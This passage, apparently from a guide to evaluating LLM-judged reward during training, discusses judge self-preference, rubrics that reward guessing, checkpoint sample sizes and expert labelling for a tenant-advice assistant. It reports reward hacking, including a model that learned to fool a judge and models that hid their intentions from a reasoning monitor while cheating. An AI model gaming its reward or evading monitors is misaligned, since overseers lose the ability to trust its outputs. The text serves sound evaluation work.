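A judge from the same model family as the assistant may favour the assistant's answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The advantage was 1.27 places for answers from the judge's own family, including its own.

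Hiding the authors' names does little to reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names, the bias fell by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric made almost no difference either. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show whose rankings were most accurate.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured self-preference on tasks where a program could check the judge's verdict. GPT-5 rarely misjudged whether code had passed a test, but it wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to ten points. Some judges were harder on their own answers there, but the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five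 models and could have been wrong. On an instruction-following test, a vote among five model families reduced the bias without removing it.

Judges from different families also make some of the same mistakes. Even when all nine judges in Kohli's panel agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one set of questions and better on two others. But in *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than every individual judge. Because these results differ, a developer should use expert labels to compare a panel with its best member before paying for the whole panel.

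A unanimous vote by judges cannot safely replace those labels. Zhou had judges from three model families mark the trained model's wrong answers, and the judges unanimously accepted 55% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. For the tenant assistant, the checking judge should not share a model family with either the assistant or the training judge, and lawyers should label some of the answers that every judge passed.

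### Test the check on questions with no valid answer

A tenant might demand, "Yes or no, can he charge me for cleaning?" when the answer depends on a clause in a lease she hasn't supplied. A good reply tells her which clause to look for. A check that scores a confident yes or no higher would reward the assistant for guessing.

*ImpossibleRubrics* tests for this fault with 169 questions that the supplied evidence cannot settle. Each question has a certificate listing what an honest answer must say and must not claim. One model writes a rubric from the question and evidence, without seeing the certificate. A second writes an answer designed to score highly, and a third scores it alongside an honest answer. A verifying model compares the second model's answer with the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if that answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as well as the honest one.

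On 150 of the questions, the test exploited between 8% and 26% of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. On 45 harder questions, it succeeded 64% of the time against a generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers. It never exploited rubrics based on the certificates, but the verifying model used the same certificates, so an error in one would have gone unnoticed.

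The result also depended heavily on the verifying model. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, Claude Opus 5 found exploitation in 33% of the 45 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. One of the benchmark's creators had earlier agreed with Claude's verdicts on 38 of 40 answers, but that sample was too small, and too different from the later answers, to show which model was right.

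The certificates needed testing too. An early one, on whether vitamin D reduces mortality, ruled out an unsupported yes but allowed an equally unsupported no. The benchmark also includes 48 questions that do have an answer, to catch rubrics that reward refusing everything. These questions were so easy that even the generic rubric scored the correct answers highest, so they didn't separate good rubrics from bad ones.

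The developer of the tenant assistant could write 40 disputes that each lack a crucial fact, then a second version of each that supplies it. In the second version of the cleaning charge dispute, the tenant quotes the relevant lease clause. An answer that says "It depends on your lease" and tells the tenant where to find the clause should pass in the first version and fail in the second. The check is too lenient on guessing if it passes a confident answer to the first version, and too lenient on evasion if it passes the hedged answer to the second.

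### Run the check at several checkpoints

A developer who checks only the first and last checkpoints can miss an improvement that later disappears. Suppose that at step 100 the tenant judge passes 56% of answers with a specificity of 0.78. True success is then 50%, compared with 43% before training and 44% at the end. The assistant improved before it learned to exploit the reward, and the developer should probably have stopped earlier.

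Some checkpoints should come early in the run. Wang's 12 pairings ran for 150 to 250 steps, and the judge's specificity fell by 30% of its starting value after an average of 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing.

The number of outputs needed depends on the change that the developer wants to detect. For two success rates a and b, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level takes about

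7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

independent outputs per checkpoint. For a fall from 60% to 50%, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385. A fall of six points, from 50% to 44%, takes about 1,080.

These figures assume that every label is correct. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, a fall in true success from 60% to 50% lowers the observed pass rate only from 62% to 55%, and detecting the fall takes about 775 outputs. If specificity also drops to 0.60, the observed pass rate rises to 65% even though the assistant has become worse, and judging more outputs would only make the developer more confident that it had improved.

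Using the same disputes at both checkpoints can reduce the number of disputes needed. If the pass or fail result differs between checkpoints on a quarter of the disputes, about 190 are enough. But answers to the same dispute tend to succeed or fail together, so ten answers to each of 39 disputes provide much less information than one answer to each of 390.

*PROBE* (2026) trained a model to provoke customer-service agents into breaking company rules, with a language-model judge contributing to the reward. For one rule, which required agents to get confirmation before changing a customer's records, the number of violations the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302 across checkpoints, but a program that checked the same rule confirmed none of them. The agents hardly ever changed any records, so the model had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread.

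### Read the outputs where the scores disagree most

For each checkpoint, the developer puts the proxy and check scores on a common scale and sorts the outputs by the difference between the two scores. The lawyers then read the 50 outputs with the largest differences. One answer to the tenant with the stained carpet scores 9.1 out of 10 on the proxy but fails the check. It states that the landlord "has no right to a cent", cites a section of the housing code that does not exist, and omits the 30-day deadline.

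The developer still has to find out why the answer scored so well. A counterfactual test, in which the developer removes the false citation and rescores the answer, can show whether the citation earned the extra points. Sometimes the check itself is wrong. If the lawyers discover that a key omits a new local rule, the developer should correct the key and rescore every checkpoint, because correcting it only for the checkpoint that did badly would bias the comparison.

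The outputs at the other end of the list also matter, because an answer with a low proxy reward that passes the check may be a short, good reply that the training judge underrates. The lawyers should also read a random sample, because answers that wrongly score well on both the proxy and the check will not appear at either end, and because only a random sample can show how common a problem is.

### Replace the check as it wears out

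Once the developer uses the check to choose a checkpoint, the check becomes part of the proxy. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and the developer scores each one on a separate sample of 385 outputs. On average, the highest-scoring checkpoint will score nearly 65% by chance alone. Larger samples reduce this error, but they don't stop the developer from favouring checkpoints that the check overrates.

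Information from the check can also leak into training in less obvious ways, such as when the lawyers find a missed deadline and the developer rewrites the reward to catch it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that even an overall score leaks information if developers repeatedly use it to decide when to stop. The effect is stronger when the check is part of the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned to hide their intentions from a monitor of their written reasoning while they continued to cheat.

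Rotating the check slows this down. The developer of the tenant assistant could prepare 1,600 disputes in four sets of 400, using one set for each training run and then retiring it. Some sets will be harder than others, so the developer should run the untrained model on each new set to get a baseline. New disputes don't fix the judge's errors, so the judge should change too. But judges share so many errors that a developer will run out of independent judges long before running out of disputes.

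A sealed check offers stronger protection. Someone outside the development team keeps the fourth set and its keys, and uses them once, on the checkpoint the team intends to release. If the assistant fails and the team retrains it in response, the sealed result has influenced the next version. One result gives the team little information, but a team that keeps retrying until it passes is selecting on the sealed set, so later attempts need new disputes.

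### Weigh the cost against cheaper signals

Expert labels are the main expense. If a lawyer takes ten minutes to label an answer and charges $90 an hour, 200 labels cost $3,000. Model verdicts cost about a cent each, based on the comparison of verifying models in *ImpossibleRubrics*, which needed 270 verdicts and cost $2.99. At that price, 1,000 verdicts cost about $11 and, even with the poor judge after training, provide as much information as 55 expert labels, which would cost $825. Model verdicts are worth buying even from a mediocre judge, as long as experts label some of the same answers.

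Measuring the training judge's accuracy before training can rule out a bad judge, but it can't replace checks during training, because accuracy only roughly predicts how well the trained policy will perform. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained policies against ten reward models, treating each in turn as the truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce very different policies.

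Adding a cheaper kind of judge doesn't make a check much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are faster and cheaper. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and combining the two kinds of judge brought only small gains.

A program can record, at almost no cost, the average length of the tenant assistant's answers and the share that mention a deadline, cite a law or only refer the tenant to a lawyer. These simple counts can't show whether the advice is good, but the developer can use a sudden change in them to decide when to pay for expert labels. A reasonable plan would be to run the counts at every training step and the model judge every 50 steps. Lawyers would label answers before training, at an early checkpoint, at the end, and wherever the counts or scores change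 sharply.

Four rounds of 200 labels would cost about $12,000 in lawyers' fees, plus the cost of writing the case keys. That is a lot for a small charity, but bad advice could get a tenant evicted. For an assistant that suggests names for pets, reading 50 random answers from each of a few checkpoints would probably be enough.
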